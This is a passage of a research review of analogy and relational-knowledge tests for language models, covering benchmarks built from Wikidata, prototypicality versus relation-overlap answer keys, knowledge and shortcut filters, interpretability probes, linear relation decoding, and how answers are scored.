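Gladkova and colleagues took most of the encyclopedic pairs in BATS from lists on Wikipedia and other websites, not from Wikidata, and there are only 50 for each relation. A version built from Wikidata could have thousands. Wikidata's "instance of" property would supply the types, and a program could check that Wikidata doesn't list any of the distractors as true. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* already uses distractors of the right type for facts written as ordinary sentences, and scores them much as BEAR does.

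The age of the models is a more serious limitation. RoBERTa dates from 2019, and no later study seems to have run all three tests on newer language models, though several have tested something similar.

Efeoglu and Paschke (2026), in *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, tested direction alone, using sentences rather than analogies. They tested five models with up to about 8 billion parameters. Each prompt gave a sentence about two people or things and asked for the relation from one to the other, with three options: the right relation, its reverse and an unrelated one. On one of their two collections, with the original names and no descriptions of the relations, scores ranged from 0.9% to 67.3%, depending on the model and the direction.

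Guessing among three options would get about a third right, so a score near zero means a model consistently gave another answer. Incorrect labels may partly explain the low scores. In one example, the expected relation from Aage Bohr to his father Niels is "child". But the Wikidata description included in some prompts defines "child" as a relation from parent to child, so the answer should be "father". The low scores are therefore poor evidence that these models confuse directions.

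In *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026) came closest to the fact test. They extended BATS to at least 100 pairs per relation and made false pairs by mismatching words of the right types. They tested the models' embeddings rather than their answers, looking for a linear map that sends the joined vectors of every true pair to zero and keeps those of every false pair away from zero. The average error was 0 for word forms. For encyclopedic relations, it was 0.47 with both GloVe and RoBERTa, and 0.45 with ModernBERT, a more recent model of the same kind as RoBERTa.

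The errors on encyclopedic relations may have little to do with what the models know. Spanish is spoken in Mexico and Peru, and Quechua is spoken in Peru but not in Mexico. For any set of word vectors,

$$(\text{Mexico}, \text{Quechua}) = (\text{Mexico}, \text{Spanish}) + (\text{Peru}, \text{Quechua}) - (\text{Peru}, \text{Spanish})$$

Any linear map that sends the three true pairs on the right to zero must also send the false pair on the left to zero. Some error is therefore unavoidable when words have several partners, even if the model encodes every language of every country.

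For recent chat models, the closest evidence concerns vocabulary. In *Assessing LLMs' Understanding of Structural Contrasts in the Lexicon*, Li, Venant and colleagues (2025) showed three models pairs of French words and asked whether each pair had a given relation. The false pairs came from closely related relations. The best model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen, got 67.5%, where guessing would get 50%. Accuracy fell as the distinctions became finer. This resembles RoBERTa's drop in accuracy from type to specific fact, but a model can know every capital and still classify French derivations poorly.

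## Questions in which every option shares the relation

London is England's capital, largest city and financial centre. An item built from the Wikidata property "capital of" uses only the first of these relations, so it understates what London and England have in common with Tokyo and Japan. Das and Balke (2025), in *From Prototypical to Relational*, built a test around such pairs. In each question, all four options have the same basic relation as the question pair, so knowing which city is the capital of which country doesn't help. The model has to decide which option has the most in common with the question pair.

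### From 584 pairs to 1,210 questions

Das and Balke looked for pairs linked by several relations at once, such as Paris and France, since Paris is both the capital of France and located in it. A pair with only one link, such as Cleopatra and "politician" (linked by "occupation"), did not qualify. They chose 20 base relations, including "capital", "shares border with", "place of burial" and "operating system". They took the pairs for "capital" and "located in" from an older collection by Mikolov and colleagues, and the rest from AnalogyKB. They kept only pairs whose members appeared together in at least five Wikipedia sentences, which probably excluded most obscure pairs. This left 584 pairs.

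To find more relations, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the Wikipedia text that mentions both members of a pair and asked it to list the relations between them. They then removed duplicates, vague relations such as "represents", opinions such as "the most romantic city in", and relations that no longer hold. This left 573 different relations, with an average of 5.5 per pair.

Most of these relations must be rare. With 584 pairs and 5.5 relations each, there are about 3,200 links, so the average relation applies to fewer than six pairs. GPT-4.1 also named the relations. If it called London a "financial centre" and Tokyo an "economic hub", the two pairs would not count as sharing that relation unless someone merged the names.

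For each question, Das and Balke took one pair and drew four others at random from the same base relation. Large groups such as capitals supplied several questions per pair, which brought the total to 1,210.

### Three answer keys

Since no option is wrong, a rule has to determine which is best. Das and Balke used three rules and scored every model against each.

The overlap key adds up the relations that an option shares with the question pair, weighted by importance. GPT-4.1 supplied the weights. It saw up to four of a pair's relations at a time and picked the most and the least important. The weight of relation r for pair a is

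$$s_a(r) = P(\text{most important}) - P(\text{least important}) + \varphi, \qquad \varphi > 1$$

and the score of option b is

$$\text{overlap}(a,b) = \sum_{r \,\in\, R_a \cap R_b} s_a(r)\, s_b(r)$$

where R is the set of relations listed for each pair. The table works through an example with invented weights and φ set to 1.5.

| Relation | Weight for London : England | Weight for Tokyo : Japan | Product | Weight for Canberra : Australia | Product |
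|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 2.3 | 1.9 | 4.37 | 2.5 | 5.75 |
| Largest city | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.10 | not shared | 0 |
| Financial centre | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.88 | not shared | 0 |
| Total | | | 7.35 | | 5.75 |

Tokyo is the right answer because it shares all three relations with London. Without the constant φ, the weights for London would be 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, and Canberra would win by 0.80 to 0.60. Because φ is greater than 1, every weight is positive and every shared relation, even an unimportant one, raises the total. The paper sets no upper limit on φ, and the larger it is, the closer the key comes to counting shared relations.

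The context key compares the Wikipedia sentences that mention both members of an option's pair with those that mention both members of the question pair. An OpenAI embedding model turns each sentence into a vector, and the option's score is the average cosine between the two sets of sentences, leaving out cosines of 0.5 or less. Only about 3% of the comparisons exceed that cut-off, so the score can depend on very few sentences.

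The third key is meant to capture prototypicality, which Das and Balke estimate from embeddings instead of human ratings like those used to train RelBERT. They combine the question pair with its base relation, as in "London, England, capital", and choose the option whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. They expect this to favour famous pairs, such as Paris and France over Ngerulmud and Palau, because the names of famous places appear together in more texts.

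### How often the models agreed with each key

The table shows how often some of the models picked the option given by each key when the prompt contained no examples or hints. Guessing would score 25% on all three.

| Model | Overlap | Context | Prototypicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWKV 1.5B | 5.5% | 10.3% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 2B | 9.8% | 14.1% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.4% | 41.8% | 44.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 29.0% | 43.9% | 47.7% |
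| GPT-4o-mini | 24.2% | 48.4% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 41.8% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29.6% | 39.8% | 41.6% |

A model that guesses on all 1,210 questions would usually score between about 22.5% and 27.5%. GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the overlap key is therefore no better than chance, and GPT-4.1's is only slightly better. The smallest models scored too far below chance on this key for random answers to be the explanation. They may have given many answers that the researchers could not use.

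Das and Balke conclude that the models rely "overwhelmingly" on prototypicality and similarity instead of comparing relations. They illustrate this with a question about Washington and the United States, where the options were Seoul and South Korea, Moroni and Comoros, Kingstown and Saint Vincent, and Ottawa and Canada. GPT-4.1 chose Ottawa, the answer under the prototypicality key, while the answer under the overlap key is Seoul. The models' explanations also support this conclusion, because even for a pair linked by "capital of", they often justified a choice by geographic closeness or cultural similarity instead of going through the relations the pairs shared.

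"Overwhelmingly" is too strong, since more than half of GPT-4.1's answers differed from the prototypicality key. The researchers also say that larger models rely more on prototypicality and similarity. That fits the two Llama 3 models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agreed with the prototypicality key less often, and with the overlap key more often, than the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

### Does the prototypicality key measure fame?

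Ottawa is closer to Washington than Seoul is, both on the map and in the kind of text that mentions it. Fame is a poor explanation for the choice of Ottawa, because Seoul is far larger and probably better known. The prototypicality key compares each option with the question pair, so it favors closeness to Washington as well as any fame.

The facts also support Ottawa as a good answer. Washington is much smaller than New York, and Ottawa is the only one of the four capitals that is not its country's largest city. The overlap key can't reflect this because it counts only relations that both pairs have. It doesn't penalize an option for a relation that the question pair lacks, such as Seoul being the largest city in South Korea.

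Das and Balke also ran a version of the test that told the models to choose the most prototypical option, and the results give another reason to doubt the key. If the key measured what the models understand by "prototypical", agreement should have risen. Agreement rose for some small models, such as Gemma 2B (from 24.8% to 37.0%), but it stayed at 52.9% for GPT-4o-mini and fell slightly for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

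People largely agree on which pairs are typical of a relation. In *A RELENTLESS Benchmark for Modelling Graded Relations between Named Entities*, Ushio, Camacho Collados and Schockaert (2023) had seven annotators rate pairs of names on a five-point scale for relations such as "known for" and "competitor of". Microsoft and Windows are a more typical example of "known for" than Apple and MacOS, since Apple may be better known for the iPhone. On average, an annotator's ranking had a correlation of 0.77 with the mean of the other six. Two rankings based on fastText vectors had correlations of only about 0.17 with the human ranking. Das and Balke used a different calculation but did not check it against human ratings.

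Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that fame can mislead a model. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, they used four-option questions with one right answer and changed only the wrong options. They measured fame by Wikipedia page views. On questions that require combining several facts, Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 67.3% right when the wrong options were less famous than the right one, and 58.7% when they were more famous. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 55.4%, while a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters stayed at about 45%. Claude and Gemini lost about nine points, but both still scored well above the 25% expected from guessing.

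When models complete analogies in their own words, they don't simply pick the most familiar word either. Liu and colleagues found that their answers tended to be rarer words than people's. For "diary is to person as crown is to ?", models answered "monarch", which raters preferred to the best human answer, "king". These were ordinary words, though, and names might give a different result.

### How reliable is the overlap key?

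The claim that models fail to compare relations depends on the overlap key, and therefore on GPT-4.1's lists and rankings. To check the rankings, Das and Balke asked seven experts familiar with the research to judge the relations of 12 pairs of countries and capitals. GPT-4.1's agreement with the experts was 0.79, compared with 0.56 for crowd workers. The result is encouraging for capitals, but the check covered only 2% of the pairs and one of the 20 base relations. The importance of a relation may be harder to judge for places of burial or operating systems. The check also didn't test whether the lists were complete.

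Gaps in the lists probably matter more than mistakes in the ranking, because each shared relation adds to an option's score. A pair that Wikipedia covers in detail will probably get a longer list, which gives it more chances to match the question pair. The overlap key itself may therefore favour famous pairs.

GPT-4.1 could not reproduce the key even when the prompt gave it the question pair's relations and their weights, and told it to find each option's relations, multiply the weights and add up the products. Its agreement with the key rose only from 29.6% to 30.9%, although the key came from its own lists and rankings. Llama 2 70B improved more, from 22.1% to 31.2%, but Llama 3 70B got worse. The models may be bad at this procedure, but the key may also depend on which relations GPT-4.1 happened to list the first time. Generating the lists again and counting how many answers in the key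 changed would help to show which.

Human answers to the 1,210 questions would help even more, but the study reports none. The plain prompt called for the correct answer without explaining what would make one option better than another. Since all four options share the base relation, a person might well choose the most typical pair, as a teacher would when explaining what a capital is. Others might choose the pair most like the one in the question. Either choice seems reasonable, and neither shows that the person missed the other relations.

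Liu and colleagues found the same kind of ambiguity in open questions. A person can write a diary or be its subject. Given "diary is to person as biography is to ?", people answered "author" and models answered "subject". Across items with this kind of relation, raters did not consistently prefer either group's reading.

Choosing the more famous option can also be a sensible guess when a question has a right answer. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) studied how models compare two things by size or a similar quantity. In most of its datasets, the more popular of the two was also the larger well over half the time. Atoms were an exception, at 24%, because light elements such as hydrogen and oxygen are better known. But Das and Balke's questions have no single right answer, so choosing the more famous option there is neither a good guess nor a mistake.

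### The same models on SAT questions

Das and Balke also ran several models on the 374 SAT questions, where only one option is right. GPT-4o scored far above the human level shown in their chart, and adding a worked example made little difference to the GPT models. That human level may not come from the SAT questions, because Das and Balke credit that half of the chart to Petersen and van der Plas, whose own comparison with people used a different set of analogies with two options per question. For the SAT questions, ACL's *SAT Analogy Questions (State of the art)*, a table of published results, lists 57.0% for the average American college applicant and 81.5% for a method that combined the votes of several people, so a model's lead depends on which human figure is used.

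GPT-4o's SAT score strongly suggests that it can compare relations, even if it saw some of these questions in training. The SAT's wrong options are meant to tempt people who go by association, and GPT-4o usually avoided them. Its 28.0% on the overlap key is more likely due to errors in the key, or to GPT-4o and the key prioritizing different shared relations, than to a general inability to compare pairs.

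The result also comes from older models. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, while *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) includes GPT-5.4, from March 2026, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026. Newer models might follow the instructions for the overlap key more accurately, but their scores would still be hard to interpret without human answers to the same questions.

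## Separating missing knowledge from failed analogy

A model that completes "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to ?" with "Aldous Huxley" may not have learned who wrote *1984*, or it may have learned this but failed to recognize that the question is about authors. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) separated the two cases by first asking each model for the facts.

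They took their word pairs from the Wikidata part of AnalogyKB. They manually removed relations that allow several answers, such as "interested in", and relations whose answers change over time, such as "head of state". Combining pairs with the same relation gave them 50,000 analogies. They tested three open models from 2023 and 2024: Llama-2-13B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. The models had to continue the text without answer options.

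### The knowledge filter and the shortcut filter

The first filter tests both facts directly. The model has to complete "The author of Persuasion is" and "The author of 1984 is", and the researchers drop the analogy for that model if it gets either one wrong.

The second filter removes analogies that the model can solve without the full first pair. The researchers prompt the model with "1984 is to", which omits the first pair, and with "Persuasion is to as 1984 is to", which omits Jane Austen. If the model still answers "George Orwell", they drop the analogy.

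If a model passes both filters but fails the full analogy, it must have failed to infer the relation or to apply it, since it knew the fact well enough to name Orwell when asked directly. This conclusion is fairly solid, but the direct question contains the word "author", which the analogy lacks. Rezaee and Camacho-Collados suspected that models answer such questions partly by associating the relation word with the names. Some of the failures could therefore come from facts that a model can produce only when given the relation word.

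If the model completes the full analogy correctly, the answer can't have come from "1984" alone, but it could still have come from association. Without the first pair, nothing shows that "1984" is a novel rather than a year, or that the answer should be a person. "Jane Austen" supplies both hints, and a model could then give the person most closely associated with the novel without using the relation "author of". A stricter check would keep the type of answer and change the relation, as in "*Hamlet* is to Ophelia as *1984* is to ?". The answer should be a character, such as Julia, and a model that still gave "George Orwell" would be relying on type and association.

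### What the filters left

| Model | Analogies left | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1,733 | 809 | 924 | 47% |
| Gemma-7B | 1,753 | 756 | 997 | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2,600 | 1,478 | 1,122 | 57% |

Only 3% to 5% of the 50,000 analogies remained for each model. Lee and colleagues mention only the knowledge filter when describing these totals, but the totals probably reflect the shortcut filter too. They do not report how many analogies each filter removed. The number removed by the shortcut filter would show how much of an ordinary analogy score could come from association.

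The shares in the last column exclude analogies that a model can solve without the first pair, so they don't estimate how well the models solve analogies in general. Suppose a model knows the facts for 1,000 analogies and solves 800 of them, including 600 that it can also solve without the first pair. The shortcut filter removes those 600, which leaves 200 right answers out of 400. The model would then score 50%, even though it solves 80% of the analogies whose facts it knows.

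Johnson and colleagues applied a similar filter to their Dutch analogies for children, which have five options each. Given only the third word, the eight models chose the right option for 28% to 62% of the analogies, compared with 20% expected from guessing. When the researchers removed the analogies each model had solved this way, accuracy on the full questions fell from 85% to 76% for GPT-4o and from 84% to 73% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. So both models could still solve most of the analogies they had failed to solve by association. Seven-year-olds scored 15% on the analogies left for GPT-4o, which is below chance and suggests that the children relied mostly on association.

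Adults also got 57% right from the third word alone, so the existence of a shortcut doesn't show that a solver used it when the first pair was available. The filter removes some genuine successes along with the doubtful ones.

### Which words the answer depends on

Lee and colleagues then examined the models' internal processing, using 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from each. All three models process text from left to right in a stack of layers. In each layer, every token has a vector called a hidden state, and a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens to it. The model predicts the next word from the hidden state of the last token, which in these analogies is the final "to".

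In the first experiment, the researchers blocked the final "to" from attending to one part of the analogy at a time, in a band of about a fifth of the model's layers. They present the results for Qwen2.5-14B as representative. Blocking "Persuasion" made little difference. Blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle and upper layers noticeably lowered accuracy on analogies the model had solved, and often changed the answer on those it had failed.

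The model processes text from left to right, so the hidden states for "Persuasion" cannot reflect anything that comes after it, which would explain why "Persuasion" matters so little. The relation could first appear in the states for "Jane Austen", which can combine the author with the novel.

The word "as" mattered too, but mainly when the model answered incorrectly. Blocking "as" in the early and middle layers changed many of the wrong answers. This measure counts any change, including from one wrong answer to another, so it shows that "as" influenced the answer, but not that it caused the mistake.

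### Turning hidden states into words

The second experiment used a method called Patchscopes to examine what the hidden states contain. Patchscopes copies a hidden state into a different prompt and has the model continue from there. One prompt lists short descriptions, such as "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", and ends with the copied state, so the model describes whatever the state represents. Another prompt gives examples of relations, such as "Peace is to olive branch: symbol of", and ends with "The Sign of Four is to" followed by the copied state. In one example, the state came from "Arthur Conan Doyle" and the model continued with "author of".

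Information about the people and works was present whether or not the model had solved the analogy, but the relation was much easier to recover when the model had solved it. Lee and colleagues conclude that failures reflect missing information in the middle and upper layers about the relation.

The test for information about a person or work was lenient because one related name from 100 Wikipedia paragraphs was enough to pass. The test for the relation has a more serious weakness because its prompt includes the other half of the pair. The prompt used to decode the state for "Don Quixote" ended in "is to Miguel de Cervantes". A model that identifies Don Quixote from the copied state can infer "author of" from the name in the prompt, even if that state contained nothing about authorship. The difference between right and wrong answers is still informative, but it might only mean that some pairs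 are easier to connect than others. Decoding the same states with an unrelated name in the prompt would help to test this.

### Repairing wrong answers

In the third experiment, the researchers tried to correct failed analogies for three relations (official language, author and composer). They first replaced the first pair of each failed analogy with the first pair of an analogy the model had solved. If the analogy still failed, they copied the hidden states of the second term ("Jane Austen") to the position of "as".

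| Failures corrected | Llama-2-13B | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a different first pair | 32.3% | 38.4% | 35.6% |
| By copying, among the rest | 25.9% | 38.1% | 30.5% |
| In total | 49.8% | 61.9% | 55.3% |

Changing only the example pair corrected about a third of the failures. Rogers and colleagues had seen the same sensitivity in static embeddings.

Lee and colleagues take the first row as the share of failures in which the model had not extracted enough from the original pair. That estimate may be too high, because some analogies are close calls and any change to the prompt will correct some answers and spoil others. They do not report how many solved analogies fail with a different first pair, which would show how much of the improvement is this kind of noise.

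The copying results suggest that some failures occur after the model has extracted the relation, whereas people usually find it easy to apply a relation once they have identified it. If copying the model's internal state from "Jane Austen" to "as" makes it answer "George Orwell", the necessary information was already present but had not reached the right place. However, the copied state contains everything the model has computed about Jane Austen, including that she is a person and a novelist, so it could also help by making the type of answer clearer.

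The copying figures are also somewhat too high. The researchers tried every combination of a layer to copy from and a layer to copy to, and reported the one that corrected the most answers. Llama-2-13B has 40 layers, which makes 1,600 combinations, so the best result will be partly due to luck. Luck is unlikely to explain all of it, because the combinations that worked followed a pattern. Copying from the early to middle layers helped most, and so did copying into the early layers. Choosing the layers on half of the failures and testing them on the other half would give a fairer figure.

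Between 38% and 50% of the failures remained after both repairs, even though the models knew the facts. Two other studies also suggest that models infer a relation and apply it in separate steps. Kang and colleagues raised SAT scores by adding a vector for the relation while the model answered. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, 2026) trained models on artificial analogies and found one mechanism that lines up the relations in two domains and another that carries a relation from one domain to the other. They report the same trends in pretrained language models.

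### Do relations have a simple form inside models?

If a model stored each relation in one simple form, researchers could read facts out of it without any prompt, and failures of wording or inference would not matter. Vector offsets were the first candidate for such a form. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested a more flexible one on GPT-J, a model from 2021 with six billion parameters. For a statement such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet", they approximated the model's computation by

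$$o \approx \beta W s + k$$

Here s is the hidden state for "Miles Davis" in an intermediate layer, and o is the final hidden state, from which the model predicts "trumpet". The matrix W and the vector k are the same for every musician. The researchers estimated them from eight examples by measuring how small changes in s affect o. They multiply W by the number β because these estimates make the effect too small. The offset rule is the special case in which βW leaves s unchanged and k is the offset.

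"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" tested whether a linear approximation could reproduce GPT-J's answers on 47 relations, using only facts that GPT-J got right. The approximation gave the same answer as the model for most subjects in 48% of the relations. Adding only a fixed offset, as word analogies do, worked much less well. For companies and their chief executives, no linear method tested matched the model more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, so a model can know facts that these methods fail to recover.

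The method could also recover facts that the model answered incorrectly. The researchers stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo, then had the model complete the sentence a third time. On nearly 12,000 prompts of this kind, the model's first choice was the true answer only 2% of the time. The linear formula, applied to the hidden state for the subject, such as "England", gave the true answer 54% of the time. The model got all of these facts right without the distraction, so its wrong answers did not come from missing knowledge.

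Frequency explains part of the difference between relations. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* reports that the linear form appeared consistently once a relation's subjects and objects had occurred together, on average, about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B and 2,000 times for GPT-J, whether the model reached that number early or late in training. The correlation between these counts and the quality of the linear form was 0.82.

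A newer explanation concerns the subject more than the relation. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on OLMo-3-7B. The linear formula matched the model for 87.5% of capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. They then measured what the model associates with each name in the prompt "... is known for", which mentions no relation. The linear formula tended to work better when these associations favoured the model's answer more strongly, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations.

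This matters for analogies because an answer that the subject readily brings to mind is also easy to reach by association. The shortcut filter may well remove the most analogies from the relations with the clearest linear form. Counting the analogies it removes for each relation would be a simple check.

Rohweder and colleagues took 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, and combined the constant k from "capital" with the country-specific part (βWs) from "largest city". This gave the capital for 12 countries, as many as when both parts came from "capital". Using k alone gave the capital for none. So k seems to select the relation, while βWs supplies information about the country. The formula is still rough, since the model itself answered correctly for all 22 countries. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) found that the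 fit of such formulas also varies with the model, the layer and the phrasing of the relation.

### Vector arithmetic in part of the hidden state

Offsets work better when researchers first remove irrelevant information from the hidden states. The state for "Athens" represents the word's spelling and capitalization as well as its meaning, and the spelling and capitalization can interfere with the arithmetic. Earlier work had found that some attention heads copy a word's meaning and others copy its exact form. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) added up the matrices of the 80 heads in Llama-2-7b that best copy meaning, then multiplied each hidden state by the result. This keeps mostly the information that those heads pass on.

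They then computed Athens − Greece + China and checked whether the nearest word was "Beijing". The transformation raised accuracy from 47% to 80%. For capitals, the arithmetic worked as well as prompting the model with five examples. This is further evidence that the very low offset scores for Llama 2 in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* came partly from the rule.

The two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Feucht and colleagues searched only among the words in the same task, so for capitals every candidate was a capital or a country. They also put "She travelled to" before every name to make clear that it was a place. But they let the question's own words count as answers, which makes the test harder than usual. With so few candidates, the result only has to resemble a capital and something Chinese to find Beijing. LRCos also relies on this combination of type and similarity.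 Comparing the scores with those for shuffled pairs would show whether the offsets contain anything more.

The transformation did not help with every relation. Offsets can't represent opposites, because the step from "possible" to "impossible" would have to equal the step back. Accuracy was also low for many relations where several subjects share an object, and for national parks and their states. However, Llama-2-7b could answer some of these questions when given five examples.

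### Scoring answers in free text

Whether an answer counts as a failure also depends on how researchers match it with the expected one. Suppose the expected answer is "George Orwell" and the model writes "Orwell" or "Eric Blair", his real name. A rule that requires an exact match rejects both. In a study with filters like those of Lee and colleagues, the effect depends on where this happens:

| Stage at which the rule rejects "Orwell" | Effect |
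|---|---|
| Direct question | removes an analogy whose facts the model knows |
| Shortcut check | keeps an analogy that the model can solve by association |
| Full analogy | counts a success as a failure |

If only the full name counts as correct, a model that always writes "Orwell" barely affects the results, because it fails the direct question and its analogy is excluded. But a model that writes the full name after "The author of 1984 is" and only the surname at the end of the analogy would be wrongly counted as failing the analogy. Lee and colleagues don't say how they matched answers. In their examples of decoded states, the same piece of music leads to both "Johann Sebastian Bach" and "J. S. Bach", so names do vary with the prompt.

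Some researchers check only the first token, which avoids the problem of endings but is often too lenient. Hernandez and colleagues did this, and so did *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), a study of Llama 3.1. When Rohweder and colleagues asked which university each of 91 people attended, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of them. That token counts as correct for anyone whose university's name starts with it, and 29 of the 69 universities in the data have such names. In 6 of the 47 relations, more than a quarter of the possible answers share their first token with another answer.

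Wikidata's aliases are a better basis for matching. A scorer can ignore capitals and punctuation, then accept any name listed for the right item. It should compare the whole answer rather than search for the name, or it would accept "Aldous Huxley, not George Orwell" when the answer is Orwell. Since many items have few aliases or none, someone still needs to read a sample of the rejected answers.

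Aliases don't help when the model confuses the person with someone else. Rohweder and colleagues found that the name of the actor Barry Sobel led their model to "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. A wrong answer about the actor would then be weak evidence of what the model has learned about him. Wikidata distinguishes such people by identifier, but the model is given only the name. Adding a short description would help, as long as it doesn't give away the answer.

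### Analogies already in the training text

A model may also have memorized the analogy. If its training text contained the complete sentence "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to George Orwell", the model could pass both of Lee and colleagues' filters and still be completing the analogy from memory. It would know both facts, fail without the first pair because part of the memorized sentence is missing, and succeed when that pair is included. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same problem for letter puzzles, because a model trained on much of the internet was probably trained on many worked analogies similar to those in a test.

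Liu and colleagues think copying is an unlikely explanation for their models' answers, even though classic analogies are common on the web. One reason is that about 59% of the distinct answers that came only from models had no counterpart among people's answers to the same question. But an answer that no participant gave could still have been copied, because the web contains far more analogies than a few dozen people can produce. The argument also doesn't apply to factual analogies, where a copied right answer and a reasoned one are the same word.

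The risk depends on how researchers made the items. The Google set has been online in full since 2013, so its analogies have had many chances to enter training text. Random combinations of Wikidata pairs are much less likely to appear there word for word, even when both facts do. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) found a similar pattern for tests in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The open training text of the OLMo models contained many of the source passages for one such test, but rarely the test items themselves.

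A search of the training text for exact matches can miss reworded copies, which are the subject of *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026). For analogies built from Wikidata, researchers can check for memorization without access to the training text. They can keep "*1984* is to ?" and put dozens of different pairs of books and authors in front of it. A model that has memorized one famous combination should do well on that one and worse on the others, while a model that uses the relation should give the same answer nearly every time.
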